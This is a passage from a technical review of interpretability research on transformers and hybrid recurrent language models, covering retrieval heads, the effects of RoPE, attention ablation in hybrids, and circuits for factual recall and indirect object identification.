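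Larger hybrids are hard to interpret for a different reason. If Qwen3.5 has few sinks, its gates alone could explain that, without any effect from its recurrent layers. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid are more closely matched, but comparing them may be a better test of sinks than of massive activations, because Sun and colleagues cite Olmo 3 for the query-and-key normalization in the variant that cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 92.

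## Retrieval heads in hybrid models

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied retrieval heads, a small group of attention heads that copy specific information from far back in a text. When a transformer failed to find a fact in its prompt and made up an answer, these heads were mostly attending to the first token, which acted as an attention sink. Unlike induction heads, which look for an exact repeat, retrieval heads can find a passage by its relevance to a question. Most layers of a hybrid model have no attention heads, so either the few remaining heads do all the retrieval or the recurrent layers do some of it.

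### A few heads do the copying

Wu and colleagues hid a sentence, the needle, in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle could answer. They counted a head as copying a token if, when the model wrote that token, the head's highest attention was on the same token inside the needle. With $g_h$ for the tokens that head $h$ copies and $k$ for the tokens of the needle, the head's retrieval score is

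$$\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}.$$

A head's retrieval score is the fraction of the needle's tokens it copies. In models from four families, 3 to 6 percent of heads averaged more than 0.1, and 45 to 73 percent scored zero. Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5 percent of the total, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50 out of 100. Masking 50 random heads lowered scores much less.

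Retrieval heads are partly redundant. One needle said that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. With only some of its retrieval heads masked, a model could mention the sandwich but leave out the park. The weaker heads also respond only to some tokens and contexts, so a fixed list of retrieval heads is a simplification. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) criticises earlier work for neglecting how attention shifts at each step of an answer.

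### Retrieval with and without RoPE

RoPE could hinder retrieval heads, since it changes the match between a query and a key as the distance between them grows. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) compared four transformers with different RoPE bases. To handle long texts, developers use a larger base, which makes most pairs of dimensions rotate more slowly. The number of retrieval heads did not fall as the base rose: Llama 2 had 42 with a base of 10,000, Llama 3.1 had 47 with 500,000, and Qwen2.5 had 59 with 1,000,000. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence against the idea that a large base prevents retrieval heads from forming.

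The fourth model, OLMo-2, had 87 retrieval heads. Masking all of them lowered its recall from 1.00 to 0.00, while masking 87 random heads had no effect. Bayram then zeroed 32 of the 128 query dimensions in each of the 30 strongest retrieval heads. Recall was 0.18 when those were the slowest-rotating dimensions and 0.98 when they were chosen at random. This fits the finding by Barbero and colleagues that content heads rely on RoPE's slowest-rotating pairs of dimensions. If a retrieval head mainly uses dimensions that hardly rotate, removing the rotation may have little effect on it.

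Removing RoPE can still change how a model finds an answer. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) gave models a list of objects in boxes and asked which box held a particular object. They then patched in an activation from a second prompt with a different list and question, and checked which box the model named. If the second prompt's target was first in its list and the model now named the first box in the original list, the activation carried a position. If the model named the box that held the second prompt's target in the original list, or gave the second prompt's answer, the activation carried content.

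They ran a controlled comparison of three models with 665 million parameters. The ratio of positional to content-based answers was 0.30 in the model with RoPE and full attention in every layer. It was 0.40 when every other layer used a sliding window instead, and 0.14 when the full-attention layers of that windowed design also lost RoPE. This last model was better at finding several items in a long text but worse at telling similar keys apart. Even the models with RoPE in every layer answered mostly by content on this task, so removing RoPE strengthened an existing tendency. None of the three models has recurrent layers, but Olmo Hybrid and Olmicro also lack RoPE in their softmax layers and may confuse similar keys for the same reason.

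### Gathering and aggregating

Retrieval often takes two heads in different layers. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) traced how models answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, where the model must output the letter of the right option. A gather head collects each option's content into the line-break token at its end. In a later layer, an aggregate head at the end of the prompt reads these line breaks and gives most weight to the one that ends the right option. Induction has a similar first step, but a gather head can summarise a whole phrase.

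To isolate the gather and aggregate steps, they removed every layer of Llama 3.1 8B after layer 17 and kept only one head in each of the last two remaining layers. The pruned model still scored 66 percent on MMLU. Removing either head lowered that score to 24 to 26 percent, about chance, while the average on six benchmarks that don't require choosing a letter stayed at 39 percent. The drop on MMLU was so large partly because the pruning had already removed any heads that could have compensated. When the full model looked up a word in a dictionary of 20 pairs, its accuracy fell from 85.6 percent to 76 percent without the gather head and to 62 percent without the aggregate head.

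Wu and colleagues had found that masking retrieval heads barely affected Mistral's MMLU score when the model answered without reasoning first. Their method for identifying the heads may explain the disagreement. A head scores only when it attends to the token the model is about to write. An aggregate head attends to a line break while the model writes "B", so it could be essential to the answer and still score zero.

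Mamba layers have implicit attention matrices, so Bick and colleagues could look for the same two steps in recurrent models. They pruned Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B in the same way, then restricted the remaining heads to the gather and aggregate patterns. MMLU accuracy did not fall. Llamba is the weaker evidence because it was trained to imitate Llama 3.1 8B, and its critical heads are in the same two layers as Llama's. Falcon-Mamba was not trained to imitate another model, and its critical heads are in layers 35 and 36 of 64.

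The recurrent heads retrieved information less precisely because their implied weights also fell on neighbouring tokens. The pruned Llama needed one aggregate head to keep 98 percent of its MMLU score, Llamba needed two to keep 95 percent, and Falcon-Mamba needed four to keep 86 percent. In another experiment, Bick and colleagues built a Mamba-2 copy of Llama by imitating each layer separately. The copy scored 33 percent on MMLU, compared with 67 percent for Llama. Restoring Llama's layer 17 raised the copy's score to 50 percent, and restoring only one head from that layer raised it to 44 percent. Restoring most other layers made no difference or lowered the score.

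They contrast this two-layer mechanism with the one-layer lookup that small recurrent models learn for associative recall, and attribute the difference to those models' synthetic training.

### Removing attention from a hybrid

If recurrent heads aggregate poorly, a hybrid should learn to aggregate in its attention layers. Bick and colleagues tested this in Zamba2-7B, which has six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer. When they stopped nine attention heads from reading anything at the last token of the prompt, MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3 to 34.9 percent, while the average on the knowledge benchmarks stayed at about 70 percent.

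In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) removed attention altogether from RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6. All three models then scored 0 percent on a needle-in-a-haystack test. Repeating the text and the question, which can help recurrent models, did not restore any retrieval.

They also tried keeping only the heads whose attention was most concentrated. Jamba's retrieval stayed nearly perfect when they kept the top five of the 32 heads in each attention layer, about 15 percent. Its MMLU score fell by 6 points, compared with about 42 points when they removed every head. Jamba's exact threshold is uncertain because they put it at six heads in one place and four in another. RecurrentGemma-9B instead lost accuracy gradually as they removed heads. RecurrentGemma-2B worked with very few heads while generating its answer, but its accuracy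 dropped to 20 percent as soon as they also removed heads while it processed the prompt.

Michalak and Abreu's experiments support their conclusion that retrieval depends on attention, but not their claim that the recurrent layers contribute nothing. They never removed the recurrent layers, so they could not test whether attention relies on them. One of their results suggests that it does. When they switched off all attention while RecurrentGemma-2B processed the prompt and restored it for the answer, the model scored 68.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent when intact. Only the recurrent layers could move information between tokens during prompt processing, yet attention could later use the resulting keys and values.

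### Which heads have to keep attention

An attention layer is a coarse unit, because most of its heads may have nothing to do with retrieval. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2026) instead selects individual heads to keep when converting a transformer into a hybrid. Bick, Xing and Gu, who also proposed the gather-and-aggregate account, ablated each of the 512 heads in Llama 3.2 1B and ranked them by how much accuracy fell on a dictionary task. They kept the top-ranked heads, replaced the rest with recurrent heads, and trained the new model to imitate the original.

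| Attention heads kept | Dictionary lookup | Share of the original's score on retrieval-heavy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2% | 49.2% |
| 5 | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 99.3% | 95.8% |

In the version with 20 attention heads and 492 recurrent heads, the team ablated each head separately and called it critical if dictionary accuracy fell below 70 percent without it. Eleven of the attention heads were critical, compared with five of the recurrent heads. The hybrid started from a transformer that already had retrieval heads, so this result shows that retrieval stays in those heads, but not where it would develop in a hybrid trained from scratch.

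Only five recurrent heads are critical, but a second test also suggests that the recurrent part matters. Bick and colleagues kept the same 20 attention heads and reduced the state size of the recurrent heads. Dictionary accuracy fell from 99.3 percent with a state size of 64 to 90.0 percent with 8 and 72.6 percent with 4. If attention alone performed the lookup, state size would not affect accuracy.

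In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a similar map of Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary transformer, before converting it into a hybrid. For each of its 448 heads, they patched in the output from a prompt with a different needle and measured how far the model's preference moved toward the wrong answer. Only 29 heads (6.5 percent) each accounted for at least 1 percent of the full effect, while 407 each accounted for less than 0.5 percent. Removing only the top few heads made retrieval collapse. The critical heads were scattered, and ten of the 28 layers contained both critical and replaceable heads.

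The map helped in choosing which heads to convert. Tan and colleagues kept softmax attention in a quarter of the heads and gave the others Gated DeltaNet. Within the original context length, the hybrid found single needles 98.7 percent of the time when they chose the softmax heads by importance, 85.6 percent when they kept the same share in every layer, and 59.4 percent when they chose at random across the network. The softmax heads in these models also had no RoPE. In an earlier version with a fixed choice of heads, removing RoPE and rescaling the queries raised the score from 35.3 to 64.7 percent. They made both changes at once, so the gain may not come from removing RoPE alone.

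In a hybrid trained from scratch, retrieval heads can form only in layers with attention, and the other layers affect when they form. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that, in models that mix full attention with sliding windows, the heads that later became retrieval heads received large gradients much earlier in training when the windows were small. The search for these heads covered only the full-attention layers, so it could not have found retrieval in other layers.

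### How recurrent layers build the query

A softmax head needs a query to look anything up, and earlier layers have to supply the information for it. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) studies this step in Qwen3.5, which uses Gated DeltaNet, and Granite 4.0, which uses Mamba-2. Each prompt contains a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", followed by a question about one key and the start of the answer. If the prompt ends with "The value of mango is", the next token should be "wood". All four main models answered correctly at least 99 percent of the time.

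They first cut off Qwen3.5-9B after each layer in turn. Retrieval stayed at chance until they included layer 19, a softmax layer that they call the reader. They then treated each run of recurrent layers between two softmax layers as one block and intervened on it in two ways. In the ablation, they set the block's recurrent outputs to zero at every position and left its MLPs in place. For the patch, they took two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions and copied the block's output at the last token from one to the other. Two blocks stood out:

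| Block in Qwen3.5-9B | Accuracy when ablated | Reader's attention to the right entry when ablated | Patch redirects the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 1.00 | 0.83 | |
| First block, layers 0 to 2 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Block before the reader, layers 16 to 18 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

Zeng and colleagues call the first block Encode and the one before the reader Address. When they patched the Address block from another prompt, the model answered that prompt's question in 97% to 99% of cases across three prompt formats, even though its own question was still in the context. Patching any other single block never redirected the answer.

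The Encode block is also essential, but for this task it doesn't need to move information between tokens. Removing just its first layer reduced accuracy to 0.05 in Qwen3.5-9B and to 0.00 in both Qwen3.5-0.8B and Granite 4.0 1B. Accuracy stayed at 1.00, however, when Zeng and colleagues replaced the whole block with a linear map that handles each token separately. The block therefore only has to pass on each token's identity in a form that later layers can use. Zeroing its recurrent outputs also raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to 1,059, so the loss of retrieval was part of a general breakdown.

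The Address block affects the reader's query much more than its keys. Zeng and colleagues tested this by computing one of the two with the block removed and taking the other from the intact model. They measured selectivity, the logarithm of the attention on the right entry minus the average logarithm for the other entries. In the intact model it was 5.45, so the right entry got about 230 times as much attention as a typical wrong one. Removing the block only for the keys lowered selectivity to 4.80, or about 120 times. Removing it only for the query lowered selectivity to 1.36, or about four times, and the reader picked the right entry only about half the time.

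The information comes from the block's recurrent state. The researchers ran both prompts up to the second-to-last token, copied the states of the three Address layers from one run to the other, and let the model process the last token normally. The answer followed the copied state in 99% of cases. Copying the block's input at the last token had no effect. By the last token, the state already holds the word to look up, and the block turns it into something the reader can use to form a query.

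This corrects the claim that recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval. Attention still does the lookup, and the recurrent layers determine the target of the lookup. The account does not locate the step that ties each key to its value. Zeng and colleagues compare the Encode block to a gather head, but when they use a map that treats every token separately, the block cannot combine information across tokens, so some other component must link each key to its value.

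### Swapping the block between model families

Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 come from different developers and have different recurrent layers, so a block that worked in both would be good evidence that they learned the same computation. Zeng and colleagues removed the Address block from one model and inserted the other model's block. They fitted linear maps between the two residual streams but left both models' weights unchanged.

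| Block taken from | Inserted in | Accuracy with no block | With only a linear map | With the other model's block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Granite 4.0 1B | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.92 |
| Granite 4.0 1B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.0 7B | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| Granite 4.0 7B | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

Scores were low with only the fitted linear map, so the map did not solve the task by itself. Inserting the other model's block with its recurrent outputs set to zero also gave at most 0.28, so the swap depends on the recurrence.

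The last row is the hardest case. Granite 4.0 7B uses two Address blocks with a softmax layer between them, and the researchers had to run the blocks back to back without that layer. They also cut off Qwen3.5-9B after its first reader, because later readers could otherwise have recovered the answer. The intact model scores only 0.75 under those conditions. The transplanted blocks recovered about a quarter of what the model had lost.

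The three successful swaps are stronger evidence of a shared algorithm than two similar-looking attention patterns would be, because one model can run the other's component. The evidence would be stronger still if the researchers had also inserted a recurrent block from another part of the donor model as a control. Many trained recurrent blocks may be able to hold on to a recent word and pass it forward, in which case the swaps would be weak evidence about the Address block in particular.

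### When ablation and patching disagree

The patch shows that the Address block in Qwen3.5-9B decides what the model retrieves, yet accuracy stays at 1.00 when the block is ablated. Without the block, the softmax layers after the reader pick up a weaker trace of the question from other recurrent blocks, which the Address block's stronger signal otherwise overrides. Someone who only ablated blocks and checked the answers would therefore conclude that the Address block is irrelevant.

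Accuracy also doesn't show how much an ablation weakens retrieval, because what remains may be enough to produce the right answer. Without the block, the average difference in raw score between the right value and an alternative fell from 23.8 to 11.6, but 11.6 still corresponds to odds of about 100,000 to 1, so the model keeps giving the right answer. Bayram had the same problem in OLMo-2, where zeroing 16 dimensions in any one retrieval head left recall at exactly 1.00. In Qwen2.5-14B, zeroing the slow dimensions in 30 percent of the retrieval heads lowered recall by only 0.045, but zeroing them in all the retrieval heads lowered it by 0.975.

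How much backup a model has varies with its size, though not in a regular way. The next table averages over the three prompt formats, which is why its figure for the 9B model is 0.92 and not 1.00:

| Model | Accuracy with Address blocks ablated | Patch redirects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.92 | 0.98 |
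| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.34 | 0.75 |

In the two largest models, several Address blocks share the job. Each block guides its own readers, and no single block can redirect the answer. The figures for these models come from ablating or patching the blocks together. The 35B model has less backup than the 27B model, possibly because it is a mixture of experts that uses only 3 billion parameters per token, but Zeng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

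Patching can also miss a mechanism if the patch is too small. In Qwen3.5-9B, patching any one of the three Address layers alone did not redirect the answer. In Granite 4.0 7B, patching the first of the two Address blocks moved the first reader's attention to the other entry but changed the answer in at most 6 percent of cases. Measuring the reader's attention as well as the answer revealed the effect. The Encode block shows the opposite error, in which an ablation makes a component look like part of the retrieval mechanism because the whole model depends on it.

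These results come from an easy task. Each dictionary has eight pairs of single-token keys and values, drawn from about 40 words. The start of the answer also repeats the key, so the Address block has to carry one word across only a few tokens, which even a small state can do. In an ordinary question, the model may have to work out what to look up from several clues, or from an instruction much earlier in the prompt. Bick and colleagues note a similar limit in their distillation study, where the heads they chose with a dictionary task may not be the ones that matter when an answer depends on several facts. A harder test would put the question before a long document and not repeat the key at the end. The recurrent state would then have to hold the key across thousands of other tokens, or attention would have to fetch the question before it could fetch the answer.

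## Circuits for factual recall and for identifying names

Retrieval heads find answers that are in the prompt. To complete "The Space Needle is in downtown", a model has to recall "Seattle" from its weights, and in transformers this kind of recall seems to depend mainly on MLPs. The original Mamba is a hard test of that finding because, unlike the recent hybrids, it has no MLPs. It also has no attention heads, which GPT-2 uses in a well-known circuit for predicting which of two people's names comes next in a sentence.

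### Two sites in a transformer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a method called causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. It runs the model three times. The clean run records every activation. The corrupted run adds noise to the words "Space Needle", so the model loses the answer. The last run keeps the noise but restores one activation to its clean value. The indirect effect of that activation is how much of the right answer's probability comes back:

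$$\text{IE}=P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle})-P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Meng and colleagues call this region the early site. They also found a late site in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which is less surprising because the model is about to produce its answer there.

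They then restored the outputs of MLPs and attention layers separately. At the early site, MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention 1.6, while attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. When they restored an early state but held the MLPs at their corrupted values, the lowest layers lost their effect. This did not happen when they held the attention layers instead. They propose that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve stored information about the subject when the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention in later layers copies this information to the end of the prompt.

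To test this, they edited facts with a method called ROME (rank-one model editing). ROME treats the second matrix $W$ of one MLP as a lookup table, with a key $k$ for the subject and an output $Wk$ for what the model knows about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME finds an output $v$ that makes the model answer "Paris" and changes the matrix to

$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v-Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}.$$

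Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, keeps the change from disturbing other entries. If $C$ is the identity and $k$ has length one, the formula becomes the delta rule with full erasure and no fading. ROME thus edits a transformer's weights much as a Gated DeltaNet layer updates its state at every token.

### The same two sites in Mamba

At each token, a Mamba layer adds to the residual stream

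$$o=W_o\,(s\odot g),$$

where $s$ comes from the convolution and the recurrence, and $g$ is a gate that depends only on the current token. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, traced 400 facts through Mamba-2.8B and compared it with Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of the same size. They replaced the subject with another real one instead of adding noise. For example, "Michael Jordan professionally played" became a prompt about Pelé, and they measured how far each patch brought back "basketball".

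Patching the residual stream revealed both sites. Up to layer 46, patching had a strong effect only at the subject's last token. After layer 46, patching the end of the prompt recovered the answer completely. The boundary between the two sites was sharper than in Pythia.

The components' roles differed between Pythia and Mamba. In Pythia, MLP outputs mattered at the early site but not at the late one. In Mamba, no component mattered only at the early site. The component $s$ mattered only at the late site, much like attention in a transformer, while the output $o$ mattered at both. The gate had a very weak effect, which was stronger at the early site. Sharma and colleagues also restored the early state while blocking one component at a time. Blocking $s$, $g$ or $o$ each weakened recall, and blocking $o$ weakened it most, partly because $o$ contains both $s$ and $g$.

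Sharma and colleagues suggest that the two sites come from reading text in order. A subject can't be identified until the end of its name, so looking it up there would help any model that predicts the next token. The Mamba result supports this explanation because Mamba's layers are so different from a transformer's, but it comes from one model. Hybrids such as Olmo Hybrid keep their MLPs, so a component that matters only at the early site could reappear in them. Running the same patches on Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid would show whether it does.

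### Editing facts in Mamba

ROME edits a matrix, and each Mamba layer has three candidates: the matrix that feeds the recurrence, the matrix that computes the gate, and $W_o$. Sharma and colleagues tried editing each of the three in every layer, using 2,000 invented facts. They checked whether the new answer became more probable than the old one, whether this still held when they rephrased the prompt, and whether facts about similar subjects stayed the same.

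Edits to any of the three matrices scored well across a range of early and middle layers, and edits to $W_o$ scored best overall. Edits to the gate matrix suddenly became less effective at some middle layers. In early layers, edits to the matrix that feeds the recurrence often failed on rephrased prompts.

ROME works on Mamba, but a successful edit does not show where the model stored the original fact, since editing any of three different matrices can install the same new fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), which Sharma and colleagues cite, had earlier found that the places identified by patching aren't necessarily the places where edits work best.

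Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a single linear map could replace the computation that takes the model from the subject to the answer. They used a separate map for each relation, or kind of fact, such as the sport an athlete plays. The maps gave the right answer for more than half the facts in 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. They did poorly in both models when a relation had many possible answers.

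### How facts reach the last token

In a transformer, researchers can block information from passing from one token to another by setting an attention weight to zero. Sharma and colleagues found this hard to do in Mamba because the convolution mixes neighbouring tokens before the recurrence processes them. They instead blocked a token's information from reaching all later tokens.

In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) intervened more precisely by zeroing single entries in the layer's implied attention matrix. For their main comparison, they used 672 facts that GPT-2 and the Mamba models all completed correctly, and applied the intervention to nine consecutive layers at a time. In every model, blocking information flow from the subject to the last token in the late-middle layers clearly lowered the probability of the right answer.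 Llama 3 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

GPT-2 depended on the relation words, such as "is owned by", in its earliest layers, while the Mamba models depended on them only in later layers. Blocking the first token hurt nearly all the transformers but had little effect on Mamba, as expected if attention sinks come from softmax normalization.

The cut leaves the convolution in place, so information from the end of the subject's name can still enter the state at the next token, which is usually a relation word. Some of Mamba's late dependence on relation words could therefore be dependence on information about the subject.

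In the original Mamba and Falcon-Mamba, cutting the last token's connection to itself in the final layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. Endy and colleagues leave the cause open. The cut may raise the probability of whichever answer the model already ranks first, which in this dataset is always the correct one. Repeating the experiment on facts the model gets wrong would test this explanation.

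Endy and colleagues also grouped Mamba's channels by how quickly their content fades. A channel that keeps half its content at each token has 0.1 percent left after ten tokens, while one that keeps 99 percent has 90 percent left. Blocking the subject's information in the slowest-fading third of the channels did about as much damage as blocking it in all of them, while blocking it in the fastest-fading third had little effect. Because these decay rates depend partly on fixed weights, researchers can find the channels likely to carry long-range information before running any prompt.

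### The name circuit in GPT-2

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of them. After "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed a drink to", for example, the next word should be "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3 percent of 100,000 examples. They traced most of this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which carry out three steps:

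1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name is a repeat. Induction heads do the same by a longer route that starts with previous-token heads.
2. At the end of the prompt, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) read this signal and change the queries of the name-mover heads, so that those heads attend less to "John".
3. The name-mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

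Two other types of head complicate this account. Negative name movers make the model less likely to predict the name they attend to. Backup name movers copy the right name only when the regular name movers are ablated, so ablating the regular ones understates their role. The 26-head circuit also failed the strictest completeness tests.

### Layer 39 in Mamba

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, looked for a similar circuit in the 48-layer Mamba-370M. Each prompt listed three names, such as Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, then repeated two of them as the givers of a present, so the right answer was the third. The model answered about 96 percent of the prompts correctly.

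To find where the names interact, they stopped every layer from moving prompt-specific information between tokens. They then unblocked layers one at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90 percent. Layer 39 always came first. Layer 15 was also in every final set of unblocked layers, while layer 0 was in only 18 percent of them.

In layer 39, the convolution moves each name one token forward before the recurrence stores it. Mamba's induction mechanism has the same delay. Nearly everything useful that the layer writes goes to the last token of the prompt. In a pruned version of the model, deleting the layer's connections to all other positions lowered accuracy only from 85.2 to 83.8 percent.

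Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could also change the model's answer to a name they chose more than 95 percent of the time. They averaged the recurrence's input for each name over 50 to 100 prompts, then subtracted one name's average and added another's. The averages were interchangeable among the three names in the first sentence, but worked much less well for the repeated names in the second. By layer 39, the model therefore already represents a repeated name differently from a new one. The convolution can't cause this difference, because in this model it reaches back only two tokens, too few to tell the third name from the fifth, so some earlier layer must mark the repeats.

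The comparison with GPT-2 is only partial:

| Step in GPT-2 small | What Mamba-370M does |
|---|---|
| Detect the repeated name | A layer before 39 marks it, but which one is unknown |
| Suppress the repeated name | No counterpart found |
| Copy the remaining name to the end | Layer 39 sends name information to the last token, and later layers turn it into an answer in some unknown way |

The missing step may happen before the end of the prompt, when a name is repeated. A recurrent layer could cancel the repeated name in its state, leaving only the other name to read. The different representation of repeated names would make this possible, but nobody has tested it. Measuring how much of each name remains in layer 39's state before and after the repetition would test this directly.

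### One task in three transformers

Recurrence may not be the reason that Mamba's circuit differs from GPT-2's, because transformers also differ from each other. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, gave the two-name task to Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token. Xu selected heads whose attention patterns matched the head types in GPT-2 and replaced their outputs with averages. The table gives the change in how often the model's top prediction was the right name, in percentage points:

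| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different type of head matters most in each model. OLMo and OLMoE were trained on similar data, so data alone is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

The three models may still share more of the algorithm than the table suggests. In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads did not change the top prediction but reduced the right name's average lead in raw score from 3.95 to 0.95. In Pythia, removing the name-mover and S-inhibition heads together made the model rank the wrong name above the right one. Previous-token heads are also part of the GPT-2 circuit, where they help detect the repeated name. The models could use the same steps but depend on them to different degrees, and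 backup heads could hide the importance of some steps. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2, would distinguish these possibilities better than removing whole groups of heads.

Xu's baseline for GPT-2 small is a reason for caution. The model preferred the right name only 57 percent of the time, while Wang and colleagues measured 99.3 percent on very similar sentences. The test setups probably differ in some way. The problem may not affect the three larger models, which preferred the right name at least 99.6 percent of the time.

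A head's attention pattern can also be a poor guide to what the head does. In another of Xu's tasks, the model had to recall which of two people lived in which city. Pythia had heads that attended to the right city, but removing the top five raised accuracy from 49 to 86 percent.

### Grouped-query attention

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in fewer heads and so makes large models easier to study. The evidence is a comparison between Pythia, where every head has its own keys and values, and Qwen2.5, where several heads share them. Venkatesh ablated heads one after another, starting with the most important, until performance had fallen by 80 percent:

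| Ablations needed | Pythia 1.4B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying names | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Induction | 22 | 6 | 28 | 6 |
| Factual recall | 50 | 1 | 93 | 1 |

The counts are not comparable, however. Each ablation in Qwen removes a shared set of values, which disables every query head that uses it (six in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and seven in the 7-billion one). The five "top heads" for names in the smaller model are heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, which all share one set, so they are the same ablation listed five times. Counted in query heads, Pythia's name circuit is more concentrated, with two heads against six. The six ablations for induction could disable up to 36 query heads, compared with Pythia's 22. The way heads are counted could explain every difference except the one in factual recall, which is too large.

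Another problem with that result is that, in both of the larger Qwen models, the same set of values in layer 0 is the most important one for names and for facts. It may do basic processing that every task needs. Xu found that ablating random heads in the first layer can be very destructive. On a task that continues sequences such as days of the week, it lowered OLMo's score by 57.5 points on average, compared with 80.5 for ablating the heads selected for the task. Venkatesh's control was a random head from a middle layer, so it can't rule out this kind of general damage. Measuring perplexity on ordinary text after the ablation would help test for it, as it did for the Encode block in Qwen3.5.

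The models also barely performed the name task on Venkatesh's prompts. Pythia 1.4B's raw score for the right name was only 0.41 higher than for the wrong one, or odds of about 1.5 to 1, so a drop of about 0.33 would remove 80 percent of the lead. In Xu's test, the smaller Pythia 1B had a lead of 4.00, or odds of about 55 to 1.

Even with better counts, the comparison would not isolate the effect of attention type. Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, but still considers grouped-query attention the simplest explanation. The factual recall prompts also had different formats for the two families. A convincing test would train two models on the same data with only the grouping changed, ablate individual query heads in both, and use random heads from the same layers as controls.

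### Factual recall in Llama and Qwen

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) traced facts in 17 transformers. In most Llama models, as in most GPT models, recall depended on early MLPs. In Qwen2.5, restoring early attention layers at the subject's last token also had a large effect. Grouped-query attention can't produce the Qwen pattern by itself, because Llama 3 uses it too. MLP size, number of heads and vocabulary size did not consistently predict the pattern either.

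Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen stores many of its facts in early attention, but their experiments give conflicting evidence. When they held the most important attention layer at its corrupted values, the early site in Qwen2.5 1.5B lost only 8 percent of its effect. Doing the same to the most important MLP removed 84 percent. They put more weight on a different test, in which setting the outputs of five consecutive early attention layers to zero at the subject's last token sharply reduced the share of Qwen's predicted words that were related to the subject.

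Attention could be necessary at this point without storing the fact. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a similar pattern in GPT-J, where restoring early attention had a strong effect but blocking it did not change the result. The paper's explanation is that attention joins the tokens of the subject's name before the MLPs look it up. Choe and colleagues still found the Qwen pattern with single-token subjects, so joining tokens cannot be the whole explanation. Early attention may prepare the subject in some other way, in which case zeroing it would damage recall wherever the fact is stored. The 84 percent drop suggests that recall in Qwen still depends heavily on MLPs, as it does in GPT-2 XL.

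## Removing attention from the later layers

Some researchers delete some of a trained transformer's attention layers and keep the MLPs, rather than replacing attention with recurrent layers. The deleted layers are mostly in the second half of the network, which contains some well-known heads. Benchmark scores often barely change, so either these heads matter less than their discoverers thought or the benchmarks don't test what the heads do.

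### Ranking layers by how little they change

He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, ranked layers by comparing the residual stream before and after each one. With $x$ for the residual stream at a token and $a(x)$ for what the attention layer adds there, the importance score is

$$S=1-\cos\big(x,\;x+a(x)\big),$$

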